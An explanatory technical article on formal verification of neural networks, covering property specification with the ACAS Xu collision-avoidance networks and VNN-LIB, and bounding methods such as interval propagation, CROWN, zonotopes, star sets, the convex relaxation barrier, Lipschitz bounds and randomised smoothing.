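# Formal verification of neural networks and the limits of fixed constraints on systems that learn

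## What a proof about a neural network states

Formal verification of neural networks uses mathematical proof to establish what a trained network can and cannot output. A typical result is that for every input in a given set, the output stays within given limits. Engineers want such results where one rare wrong output could kill people, as in aircraft collision avoidance or vehicle control. The methods grew out of verifying ordinary programs. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) traces them to 1949, when Alan Turing proved that a short program for computing factorials always stops and gives the right answer. Verification of neural networks came much later. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved properties of networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could handle. Since 2020, researchers have held a yearly competition for verification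 programs, VNN-COMP.

A proof about a neural network covers one fixed network and one precisely stated claim. If the network keeps learning after the proof, it becomes a different function, and the proof no longer applies. The claim can also be the wrong one to prove, because what an engineer can state precisely often differs from what the engineer wants.

### From weighted sums to a claim about every input

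A neural network takes in a list of numbers and computes another list of numbers. Its units sit in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer before by fixed weights, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A very common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. If $V_{i-1}$ is the list of values in one layer, the next layer computes

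$$V_i = \max(0,\; W_i V_{i-1} + B_i),$$

where $W_i$ holds the weights and $B_i$ the biases.

Albarghouthi's smallest example has one input, one weighted sum and one ReLU: $f(x) = \max(0, 2x + 1)$. Training chooses numbers such as the 2 and the 1. A training program starts from arbitrary weights, then repeatedly compares the network's outputs with the desired outputs on a set of examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Anyone can read the trained weights, but when there are thousands of them, reading them does not reveal how the function behaves on inputs outside the examples.

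Testing alone cannot prove that $f(x)$ is at most 3 whenever $x$ lies between 0 and 1. A tester might try 0, 0.5 and 1 and get 1, 2 and 3, but even a million more trials would leave infinitely many inputs untried. A one-line proof covers every input in the range: if $x \le 1$ then $2x + 1 \le 3$, and ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. The claim that $f(x)$ is at least 1 whenever $x$ lies between −1 and 1 is false, since $x = -0.25$ gives 0.5.

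Both claims are properties. A property is a precise statement that whenever the input lies in a given set $X$, the output satisfies a given condition:

$$\text{for all } x \in X,\quad f(x) \text{ satisfies the output condition.}$$

The specification is the full set of properties that a system must satisfy, written in a formal language. A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or find a counterexample. A counterexample is an allowed input on which the network breaks the property, such as −0.25 above.

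A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that always returned "unknown" would be sound. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, describe the practical choice between incomplete methods, which run fast but sometimes return "unknown", and complete ones, which may need time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

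### The ACAS Xu networks

The field's standard example is ACAS Xu, the version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It advises an aircraft, the "ownship", whether to turn away from another, the "intruder". Its developers first stored the advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which was worryingly large for certified avionics hardware. Katz and colleagues describe a later prototype that replaced the table with 45 neural networks, which together take up less than 3 megabytes.

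Seven measurements describe an encounter. Two of them, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, select the network. There are five possible previous advisories, and the designers fixed nine values for the time, from 0 to 100 seconds, which gives the 45 networks. The selected network takes the other five measurements as input and outputs a score for each of the five advisories: clear of conflict (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLU units in six hidden layers, the layers between input and output.

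Testers of such systems had previously relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters. The measurements vary continuously, so untested encounters lie between any two simulated ones, and Katz and colleagues judged simulation insufficient for showing that no faulty advice exists. They wrote ten properties. The third, in words, is that if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the ownship, the network does not output "clear of conflict". In numbers, the input set is this:

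| Input | Meaning | Range in property 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $\rho$ | distance to the intruder, in feet | 1,500 to 1,800 |
| $\theta$ | direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading, in radians | −0.06 to 0.06 |
| $\psi$ | heading of the intruder relative to the ownship's, in radians | at least 3.10 (π is exactly opposite) |
| $v_{\text{own}}$ | speed of the ownship, in feet per second | at least 980 |
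| $v_{\text{int}}$ | speed of the intruder, in feet per second | at least 960 |

The output condition is that the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest of the five. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks they tried. They left out the three networks for encounters in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict and at least 60 seconds remained before loss of vertical separation.

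### Local and global robustness

Writing property 3 took knowledge of aircraft. The property that researchers have studied most, local robustness, needs almost no knowledge of the task. It is the property that a classifier's answer does not change for any input within a set distance of one example. With $x_0$ for the example and $\delta$ for the distance:

$$\text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x - x_0\|_\infty \le \delta,\quad \text{class}(f(x)) = \text{class}(f(x_0)).$$

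The norm $\|\cdot\|_\infty$ is the largest change in any single number, so the formula allows every pixel in a photograph to change by up to $\delta$ at once. Researchers began studying this property after finding that changes too small for a person to notice could make an accurate image classifier give a wrong answer.

Katz and colleagues tested local robustness at five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At three of the points, they proved that the advisory stays the same for every input within 0.1, the largest distance they tried. At another, they found a counterexample within 0.05 but proved that the advisory stays the same within 0.025. A network can evidently be more robust at one point than at another, so a proof at one point does not show how robust the network is elsewhere. Local robustness also does not mean that the answer is right, because a classifier that gives the same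 answer to every input is robust everywhere.

Global robustness applies to the whole input space. A classifier with more than one answer has a boundary between classes, and two inputs on either side of it can be arbitrarily close, so global robustness can't require every pair of nearby inputs to get the same class. Katz and colleagues instead require that, for any two inputs within $\delta$ of each other, each score differ by at most $\epsilon$. To check this, the verifier has to analyze two copies of the network, with twice as many ReLU units, and can't limit its search to a small region. They managed it only for small networks. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes another approach, which allows nearby inputs to get different classes only where the network's confidence is low.

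### Writing the property for a tool

Most verifiers read properties in a language called VNN-LIB and the network from a separate file in ONNX, a common format for storing trained networks. A VNN-LIB file specifies the conditions for a counterexample. For property 3, the encounter must lie in the table's ranges and "clear of conflict" must get the lowest score.

The numbers in the file are not feet and radians, because the benchmark's networks work on rescaled inputs. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*, a worked example from the maker of MATLAB, lists the constants. For distance, one subtracts 19,791.091 and divides by 60,261, which turns 1,500 feet into about −0.3035. With the other inputs treated likewise, limits rounded outwards so that no encounter drops out, and speeds capped at 1,200 feet per second, the heart of the file looks like this:

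```
; the encounter
(assert (>= X_0 -0.3036))   ; distance
(assert (<= X_0 -0.2985))
(assert (>= X_1 -0.0096))   ; direction of the intruder
(assert (<= X_1  0.0096))
(assert (>= X_2  0.4933))   ; heading of the intruder
(assert (<= X_2  0.5))
(assert (>= X_3  0.3))      ; speed of the ownship
(assert (<= X_3  0.5))
(assert (>= X_4  0.3))      ; speed of the intruder
(assert (<= X_4  0.5))

; clear of conflict (Y_0) has the lowest score
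(assert (<= Y_0 Y_1))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_2))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_3))
(assert (<= Y_0 Y_4))
```

The verifier searches for five inputs that make every line true when the Y values are the network's outputs on those inputs. If it finds some, it returns them with the result "satisfiable", and an engineer can run the network on that exact encounter. If it shows that none exist, it returns "unsatisfiable", and the property is proved. A newcomer may well confuse the two results, because "satisfiable" means that the property fails.

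The writer of the file has to negate the desired behaviour, which is easy to get wrong. If the writer entered the desired behaviour itself, the verifier would search for a single encounter with acceptable advice, find one immediately and return "satisfiable", which doesn't show whether the advice is acceptable in the other encounters. For local robustness, negation also changes the structure of the formula. "The right class scores higher than all the others" becomes "at least one other class scores as high or higher", which is a list of alternatives joined by "or".

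The competition used version 1.0 of VNN-LIB for years despite serious gaps. The format had no written grammar, so different verifiers accepted different dialects. It could not specify whether the arithmetic involved real numbers or the limited-precision numbers that computers use. It was also verbose. Cordeiro and colleagues mention a robustness property for one small image that takes one line of mathematics but a couple of thousand lines of VNN-LIB.

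The gap that caused users the most work was that a file could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. To compare two networks, or two runs of the same network, people merged them into a single larger network, so the network they verified was not the one they deployed. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the competition's benchmarks still contain such workarounds. The designers of one benchmark, about steering an aircraft on a taxiway, needed to compare the output with a formula in the inputs, so they added a connection that copies the inputs to the output. The designers of another, about power grids, needed sines and cosines, so they built them into the network.

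*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) sets out the replacement. A file now begins by declaring one or more networks, with the number type and dimensions of each input and output. It can also place conditions on the values inside hidden layers. One network can be declared "equal to" another, which global robustness requires, or "isomorphic to" another, meaning that they share a structure but differ in their weights, as a network does before and after retraining. These declarations let a verifier reuse the bounds computed for one network when it checks the other. Choosing the number type "real" lets the verifier calculate as if arithmetic were exact, but the result may then fail on the actual machine. Roy and colleagues also defined the mathematical meaning of each file and wrote the whole standard in Agda, a language for computer-checked proofs.

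The two accounts disagree about whether version 1.0 could express linear arithmetic. Ladner and colleagues say it could not, whereas Roy and colleagues credit it with the same arithmetic operations as version 2.0. Version 1.0 had no written grammar, so each account may describe what particular tools accepted. Adoption of the new version has been quick, and every benchmark in the main track of the 2026 competition came with a version 2.0 specification. The new version still expresses a query about whether an input exists, so the property must still be negated. Two higher-level languages, CAISAR and Vehicle, let a user write "for all" directly and leave the translation to a compiler.

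### How a property goes wrong

A verifier cannot check that a property is the one its writer meant. Suppose the writer of property 3 mistakenly uses degrees instead of radians and requires the intruder's heading to be at least 178, while another line keeps it below π. No number satisfies both lines, so the verifier correctly returns "unsatisfiable", as it would after a real proof. Such a property is vacuous, meaning it is true because its input set is empty. A simple check is to delete the lines about the outputs and run the verifier again. It should then find an input, unless the property is vacuous.

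Even an input set that isn't empty can be very small. The sample version 1.0 query that Roy and colleagues print fixes every input at exactly zero, so a proof of it would cover no more than a single test. That query only illustrates the format, but property 3 is a real property and its input set is small too. The aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet apart, so they would meet in less than a second. The set takes up about one part in forty million of the full input space that Katz and colleagues use elsewhere (distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, speeds up to 1,200 feet per second). It is also lopsided, because a relative heading of −3.10 radians is as nearly head-on as one of 3.10, but only the positive value satisfies the inequality. These limits don't make the proof wrong, but Katz and colleagues proved a much smaller claim than "the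 network never outputs 'clear of conflict' when an intruder is coming straight at it."

Property 2 has the opposite fault, because it requires too much. When an intruder is at least 55,947 feet (about 17 kilometres) away and far slower than the ownship, "clear of conflict" must never get the worst score. Katz and colleagues checked this property on the 36 networks whose previous advisory was a turn, and 35 violated it. Reviewers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. A counterexample to property 8, by contrast, exposed a real disagreement between a network and the lookup table, and the researchers planned to retrain the network. The verifier returned "satisfiable" in both cases, so people who knew the system had to judge whether the network or the property was wrong.

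This benchmark now has 186 combinations of network and property. The best tools in 2026 proved 139 of them and refuted 47, but a refutation does not necessarily indicate a fault, as property 2 shows.

### Concepts that nobody can write as inequalities

The ACAS Xu properties could be written because each input has a physical meaning. "Directly ahead", for example, is a range of angles. When a network takes camera images, its inputs are pixel brightnesses. Thousands of them change if a pedestrian takes one step, and no set of ranges on them defines "is a pedestrian". Albarghouthi points out that this is why people use a network: if they could define the task mathematically, an ordinary program would do. Even the set of meaningful inputs is hard to define. Every grid of pixel values is technically an image, as *CAMUS* (2019) notes, but few of them show anything, and nobody can describe which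 ones do.

The usual fallback is local robustness around labelled examples. The specification is then a set of small regions, one around each picture in a dataset. Cordeiro and colleagues call this a stand-in for the set of realistic images, which has no precise definition. A new photograph of a pedestrian will normally fall outside all these regions. *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* (2022) calls the approach "data as specification" and proposes regions made up of all the inputs that switch a chosen group of the network's units on and off in the same pattern. This method could verify a significant fraction of test images that the network had not seen. The new regions are far larger, but the network being tested determines their borders, and a person cannot easily tell which pictures lie inside.

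Other researchers use a second system to supply the missing concept. *CAMUS* uses a simulator, defining a pedestrian as whatever the simulator draws when set to draw one, and the property covers all scenes the simulator can produce. *Generate and Verify* (2020) similarly uses a generative network that turns a description of a scene, such as the position of an object, into an image. The verifier treats the generator and the perception network as one function, so a counterexample is a readable scene description, which the generator can turn into the image on which the network fails.

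*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) uses a second network, trained to recognise stop signs, in place of a definition of a stop sign. The property can then be that whenever this network detects a stop sign, the driving network outputs "decelerate". The paper warns that the two networks must learn from different data, or they may make the same mistakes. *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (2024) takes its concepts from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, which allows conditions such as "an image with ears is never classified as a truck".

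These methods yield properties that a person can read, and the proofs are valid, but each proof holds only relative to the simulator, generator or second network it relies on. If the stop-sign recogniser misses signs half covered by snow, the property does not cover those signs, and the driving network can satisfy it while ignoring all of them. The unproved part of the argument has moved from the driving network to the recogniser, where it may be easier to test.

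A milder form of this problem affects ordinary data. People think in concepts such as "yes" and "no", but a network receives numbers, a mismatch Cordeiro and colleagues call the embedding gap. If 0 stands for no and 1 for yes, a property should cover only those two values. Listing separate values slows verifiers down, though, so people writing properties commonly allow the whole range from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a counterexample at 0.97, a value that stands for neither yes nor no.

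### "Never" and "eventually"

Each of the ten ACAS Xu properties concerns a single pass through a network, with one input and one set of scores. A flight involves a long series of such passes, with the aircraft moving between them. Katz and colleagues left it to later work to determine whether following the advice prevents collisions.

For behaviour over time, computer scientists distinguish safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, as in Albarghouthi's example of a factory robot that must not exceed a speed limit near people. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for instance that the robot delivers its load or that the aircraft returns to its course. One recording of the robot going too fast near people refutes the safety property, but no recording, however long, can refute the claim that the robot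 will eventually deliver its load, because it might do so just after the recording ends.

Safety properties are therefore easier to check, and a system that does nothing useful can satisfy them. A network that always output "strong right" would satisfy ACAS Xu properties 3 and 4, which forbid "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead, and property 5, which requires "strong right". It would fail properties 6 and 10, which also concern a single pass through the network but require "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away.

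Engineers have two common ways to turn an "eventually" claim into one a verifier can check. One is to set a deadline. "The robot delivers within ten minutes" is a safety property, since a ten-minute recording can refute it. The other is to find a number that measures progress, never drops below zero, and falls by at least some fixed amount at every step until the system reaches its goal. Since the number cannot fall forever, the system must reach the goal. The verifier then needs to prove only a claim about one step from any state in a given set, which has the same "for all $x$ in $X$" form as property 3. Control engineers use a closely related device, the Lyapunov function, to prove that a system settles down. One of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe requires such a proof for a neural network flying a small four-rotor drone. To make the problem manageable for verifiers,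 its designers replaced the drone's equations of motion with another small network trained to approximate them, so the proof applies to that approximation of the drone.

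## Computing bounds on a network's output

A verifier can prove that an output never exceeds a limit by finding an upper bound on the output that is within the limit. It doesn't need the exact maximum, which is hard to find. Katz and colleagues proved the problem NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. Most verifiers therefore start with a relaxation, a simpler set or inequality that contains everything the network can do and usually more. If everything in the relaxation satisfies the property, so does the network. Otherwise, the result is "unknown", because the property may be false or the relaxation may be too loose. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *E-Globe* that a relaxation doesn't show how far its bound is from the true optimum.

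A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to compare the main methods. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

$$y = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

The property to prove is $y \le 2.5$, which is true because the maximum of $y$ is 2. When both ReLUs are active, $y$ equals $2x_1$, and when only one is active, $y$ equals $x_1 + x_2$ or $x_1 - x_2$. None of these can exceed 2.

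### Intervals

Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, works forward through the network and computes a lower and an upper limit for every unit. For the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. For the lower limit, it does the reverse. At a ReLU, it applies the ReLU to both limits.

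In the example, the ReLU inputs are $z_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $z_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both range from −2 to 2, so both ReLU outputs range from 0 to 2, and the computed range for their sum is 0 to 4. Since 4 is more than 2.5, the proof fails.

The ranges for the individual ReLUs are exact, but the final addition makes the output bound loose. The value $z_1 = 2$ requires $x_2 = 1$, while $z_2 = 2$ requires $x_2 = -1$. Interval arithmetic keeps only the two ranges and ignores their shared dependence on $x_2$, so it adds two maxima that can never occur together. However, it is very fast, requiring only about twice the computation of running the network once.

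### Linear bounds

A method called CROWN keeps that link by bounding the output with linear functions of the inputs. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, introduced it, and DeepPoly is mathematically the same method under another name. Weighted sums are linear already, so only the activation functions need replacing. For a ReLU whose input $z$ lies in $[l, u]$, there are three cases. If $u \le 0$, the output is always 0. If $l \ge 0$, the output is always $z$. Otherwise the ReLU is undecided ("unstable" in the literature), and two lines enclose it:

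$$\alpha z \;\le\; \text{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the origin, and any slope $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 is valid.

LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, set out the order of work in a recent implementation:

1. An interval pass gives first values of $l$ and $u$ for every unit and so identifies the undecided ReLUs.
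2. For these ReLUs, the tool tightens $l$ and $u$ by running the procedure in steps 3 and 4 with the ReLU's input in place of the network's output. Tighter limits bring the two lines closer together.
3. Starting from the output, the tool replaces each ReLU in the last hidden layer with a line. For an upper bound on the output, it uses the upper line where the ReLU has a positive coefficient and the lower line where the coefficient is negative. It then substitutes the weighted sums of the layer before, and repeats until only the inputs remain.
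4. The result is a linear function of the inputs. Its maximum over a box is easy to compute, because each input simply goes to one end of its range.

In the example, $l = -2$ and $u = 2$, so the upper line is $z/2 + 1$. Substitution gives

$$y \;\le\; \frac{z_1}{2} + 1 + \frac{z_2}{2} + 1 \;=\; x_1 + 2 \;\le\; 3.$$

The two $x_2$ terms cancel, which does not happen in interval arithmetic, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. It is still above 2.5 because of the gap between each ReLU and its line. At $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, each ReLU outputs 1, but its line gives 1.5.

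The free slope $\alpha$ matters for the lower bound. With both slopes at 1, the lower bound is $2x_1$, which can fall to −2. With both at 0, it is 0, which is exact. CROWN chooses slopes by a rule of thumb. Its optimised form, α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, proposed, adjusts them by gradient descent to make the bound as tight as possible. If $L(x, \alpha)$ is the linear lower bound, the aim is

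$$\max_{\alpha}\; \min_{x}\; L(x, \alpha).$$

Every lower-line slope between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so a tool can stop adjusting the slopes at any time, though the bound may be looser than it could be. Adjusting them can't improve the upper bound of 3 in the example, because both ReLUs have positive coefficients and the bound therefore uses only their upper lines, whose slopes are fixed. In deeper networks, negative coefficients bring lower lines into the upper bound too, so the adjustable slopes affect both the upper and lower bounds.

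These methods owe much of their popularity to speed. Zhang and colleagues could bound a network with more than 10,000 units in about a minute on one processor core. The backward steps are mostly matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on graphics processors. According to LeCates and Wu, α-CROWN underlies the top two tools in two successive VNN-COMP competitions. Their own tool, like the others, rounds its calculations, so its bounds are sound only up to rounding error.

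The bound also depends on how a tool formulates the property it checks. For local robustness, LeCates and Wu add a final layer that computes the difference between two classes' scores, and bound that difference directly. Bounding each score separately and checking that the ranges don't overlap would discard what the scores have in common, much as interval arithmetic does.

### Zonotopes and star sets

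Other tools work forwards and describe the values a layer can take as a geometric shape, such as a zonotope. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its own variable that ranges freely between −1 and 1. Weighted sums map one zonotope exactly to another. When a ReLU is undecided, the tool encloses its graph between two parallel lines and adds a variable for the width of the band. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) identifies this method with linear bound propagation in which the upper and lower lines must have the same slope.

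In the example, the band runs from $z/2$ to $z/2 + 1$. With new variables $e_1$ and $e_2$, the output becomes $x_1 + 1 + (e_1 + e_2)/2$, which ranges from −1 to 3. The upper limit equals CROWN's, but the lower limit is worse because a lower line with slope ½ drops below zero.

A star set also has a centre and directions, but its variables must satisfy a list of linear inequalities instead of ranging freely. This lets it take the shape of any convex polytope, a region with flat sides and no dents, whereas a zonotope must be symmetric about its centre. An undecided ReLU adds one variable and three inequalities, which require the output to be at least 0, at least $z$, and at most the upper line. Star sets are more accurate than zonotopes but take more computation. A zonotope's range in any direction can be found by adding up absolute values, but finding each limit of a star set requires solving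 a linear program, which means maximising a linear function subject to all the inequalities. These programs grow with every undecided ReLU. A tool can also keep star sets exact by cutting them in two at each undecided ReLU, but this can double their number each time.

| Method | Range found for $y$ | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 to 4 | about two runs of the network |
| Zonotope | −1 to 3 | one forward pass, with a new variable for each undecided ReLU |
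| CROWN with the best slopes | 0 to 3 | backward passes for undecided ReLUs and the output, repeated while the slopes change |
| Star set, without cutting | 0 to 3 | linear programs that grow with each undecided ReLU |
| True range | 0 to 2 | |

### The convex relaxation barrier

Three of the methods give a bound of 3 because they relax each ReLU separately. On $[l, u]$, the three inequalities of the star set enclose a triangle, which is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph, the smallest convex set that contains it. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Any convex relaxation that treats a ReLU alone, as a relation between its single input $z$ and its output, must contain the whole triangle. At $z_1 = z_2 = 1$ the triangles allow an output of 1.5 from each ReLU, so no such method can prove a bound below 3 without splitting the problem into cases.

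Salman and colleagues showed that this limit, which they called the convex relaxation barrier, applies to a family of verifiers. They proved that the dual of the exact problem, in which penalties replace the constraints, gives the same bound as the best layer-by-layer convex relaxation. The limit therefore also applies to methods that work on the dual to avoid relaxing the network. The proof assumes that each activation function acts on separate inputs, as ReLU does, and that the curves enclosing it have finite slope.

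They then used more than 22 processor-years of computation to measure how much the barrier matters in practice. One of their networks, trained on deliberately altered images to make it robust, had two hidden layers of 100 units and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They wanted to know what share of test images the network misclassifies, either unaltered or after some change of up to 0.1 in each pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. An exact solver with an hour's time limit placed this share between 16% and 34%. The best triangle relaxation could prove only that it was at most 62%, and a fast approximation to that relaxation gave 71%. Using the best relaxation instead of the approximation therefore lowered the bound by nine points, but left it at least 27 points above the true share. The barrier is a much smaller problem for networks trained using such a relaxation. For one of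 these, the relaxation gave a bound of 17%, and the true share was 14%.

The barrier also depends on bounding each ReLU using only the single number $z$. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) still takes one ReLU at a time but uses the separate inputs that make up $z$. In the example, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ is at most $1 + x_2$, because $x_1 \le 1$ and $1 + x_2$ is never negative. Likewise, $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ is at most $1 - x_2$. Adding the two bounds gives $y \le 2$, which is exact and proves the property.

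Both inequalities belong to a family that Tjandraatmadja and colleagues derived. The family describes the tightest convex relaxation of one ReLU together with its weighted sum, assuming each input ranges independently over an interval. A ReLU with many inputs can need exponentially many of these inequalities, but an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of inputs can find the most useful one at a given point. On the image classifiers the researchers tested, a fast method that picks inequalities as it runs outperformed the best possible triangle relaxation. Units in later layers share inputs, so the independence assumption usually fails there and some of the gap remains.

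### Could a different network have exact bounds?

Many different networks can compute the same function, and a relaxation may be exact for one of them and loose for another. If every function had at least one network with exact bounds, loose bounds would result from the choice of network, and better training might tighten them.

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) describes a classification task for which no such network exists. The task has three points on a line: −2 and 2 should get a negative output and 0 a positive one. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so a classifier can be locally robust at every distance below 1. Mirman and colleagues proved that interval analysis cannot establish this robustness for any feed-forward ReLU network, whatever its size or shape. If a network is robust at all those distances, its output must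 cross zero exactly at −1 and 1. Their main theorem implies that when a ReLU network has the same output at two inputs, the range that interval analysis computes for some smaller interval strictly between them includes that output. Here, the computed range for some interval inside (−1, 1) includes 0, although the network's output is positive throughout that interval.

The result depends heavily on the phrase "every distance below 1". *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier theorem that, for any continuous function on a closed, bounded region and any tolerance, some ReLU network has interval bounds within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. A provable classifier for the three points therefore exists at a fixed distance of 0.99, although it may be very large and training may never find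 it.

For networks with a single hidden layer, Mirman and colleagues proved a limit that also holds at fixed distances. In their setup, points are spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, and the network must output exactly 1 or −1 at each point. For any distance $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, interval analysis cannot prove robustness at that distance once there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, which is nine points for a distance of 0.5. Robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of such points, so the limit comes from interval analysis.

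Triangle bounds do better than interval bounds when the network has one input. Baader and colleagues showed that every convex piecewise linear function of one variable can be computed by a ReLU network with exact triangle bounds, whereas no ReLU network for $|x|$ has exact interval bounds on every interval. With two inputs, no finite ReLU network that exactly computes even a function as simple as $\max(x_1, x_2)$ has exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof considers a region around a point where $x_1 = x_2$, small enough that any ReLU that switches within it does so along that line. In that region, the network's triangle bounds can be no tighter than those of $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. When both inputs range from 0 to 1, the triangle upper bound on that expression is 1.5, but its true maximum is 1.

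### Relaxing several neurons together

A relaxation can also enclose several ReLUs at once. In the running example, the possible pairs $(z_1, z_2)$ fill the diamond $|z_1| + |z_2| \le 2$, so $z_1$ and $z_2$ can't both be large. The two ReLU outputs add up to at most 2 throughout the diamond, so their joint convex hull satisfies the same inequality, and the bound is exact. If a tool used only the separate ranges of −2 to 2 for $z_1$ and $z_2$, the joint hull would be no tighter than a separate triangle for each ReLU.

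Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved that such relaxations can't bound every network exactly, however much computing power is available. They considered the strongest possible relaxation that proceeds one layer at a time, which takes the convex hull over all the neurons in the layer. For any input set that is a convex polytope with more than one point, and for any number $T$, there is a ReLU network on which this relaxation misses the true minimum by at least $T$.

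In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to a small triangle with two spikes, whose tips are at (2, 0) and (0, 2). The point (1, 1) lies halfway between the tips, so it belongs to the convex hull of the layer's outputs, but no input produces it. The rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$, which is 0 at (1, 1) and at least 1 at every point the first layer can produce. The relaxation can't exclude (1, 1), so its lower bound is at most 0, while the true minimum is 1. Scaling up the output weights makes this error arbitrarily large.

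Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the limit. Suppose a relaxation handles any fixed fraction of a network's layers at once, say 99%. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their input on unchanged until the two halves of the example are too far apart for the relaxation to handle together. Only a relaxation of all the layers at once is always exact, and computing that is as hard as the original problem. The limit also holds for two common smooth activation functions, the logistic sigmoid and tanh. All the proofs have passed the proof checker Lean. They cover only the worst case, in which a network is chosen to defeat a given relaxation, so the error on networks that people train could be much smaller or just as large.

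Mao and colleagues also prove that, for any ReLU network and any one polytope of inputs, another network computes the same outputs there and gets exact bounds from the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation. They contrast this with the failure of triangles on the max function, but they require exact bounds only on one chosen set, while Baader and colleagues require them on every box. Even interval arithmetic can meet the easier standard. In the running example, replace $y$ with $2 - \text{ReLU}(2 - y)$, which changes nothing because $y$ never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic then gives $2 - y$ the range −2 to 2 and the final output the range 0 to 2, which is exact. This is useless in practice, since whoever adds the extra ReLU must already know the answer. The max function itself is better evidence for joint relaxations. On $x_2 + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, a relaxation that considers both incoming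 values gives the correct maximum of 1.

Computing time limits how much of this working tools can use. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) compute joint bounds for only a few neurons, chosen by the rules of thumb that verifiers already use to decide which ReLU to split. Adding this method to the verifier Marabou let it solve 49% more local robustness problems on MNIST networks and cut running time by 17%. The comparison was with other bounding methods inside Marabou, so it doesn't show whether joint bounds would also help the fastest α-CROWN tools.

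### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If $K$ is such a constant for $f$, then for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K \, \|x - x'\|.$$

This gives local robustness directly. If the right class leads every other by at least $m$ at some example, and no difference between scores can change faster than $K$, then the answer stays the same at every distance below $m/K$. One constant serves for all examples, whereas bound propagation has to start again for each. (The same idea can limit the effect of a change in the weights, which matters when a network is updated.)

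The simplest way to get a constant is to multiply the norms of the weight matrices, which measure how much each layer can stretch a change. ReLU adds no factor because it never stretches a change. In the running example, with distance measured by the largest change in any input, each of the two layers has norm 2, so $K = 4$. Since $y = 0$ at the centre of the square and no input is more than 1 away from it, this gives $y \le 4$, which is no better than the interval bound. The smallest valid constant is 2, which would give the exact bound, but finding it meant checking the slope for every combination of active and inactive ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues note that bounds from weight norms can be very loose because they don't account for how ReLU behaves. Sampling slopes gives a closer estimate, but it doesn't give a guaranteed bound because a sample can miss the steepest place.

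### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing avoids analysing the network's layers altogether, and in return it certifies a different classifier. Starting from any classifier $f$, define a smoothed classifier $g$. To classify $x$, $g$ adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every number in $x$ and returns the class that $f$ would give most often. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved in 2019 that if $f$ returns class A on the noisy inputs with probability at least $p$, and $p$ is more than ½, then $g$ returns A for every input within

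$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

of $x$. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the distance is Euclidean, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The theorem needs no assumption about the structure of $f$, so it applies to networks far too large for bound propagation.

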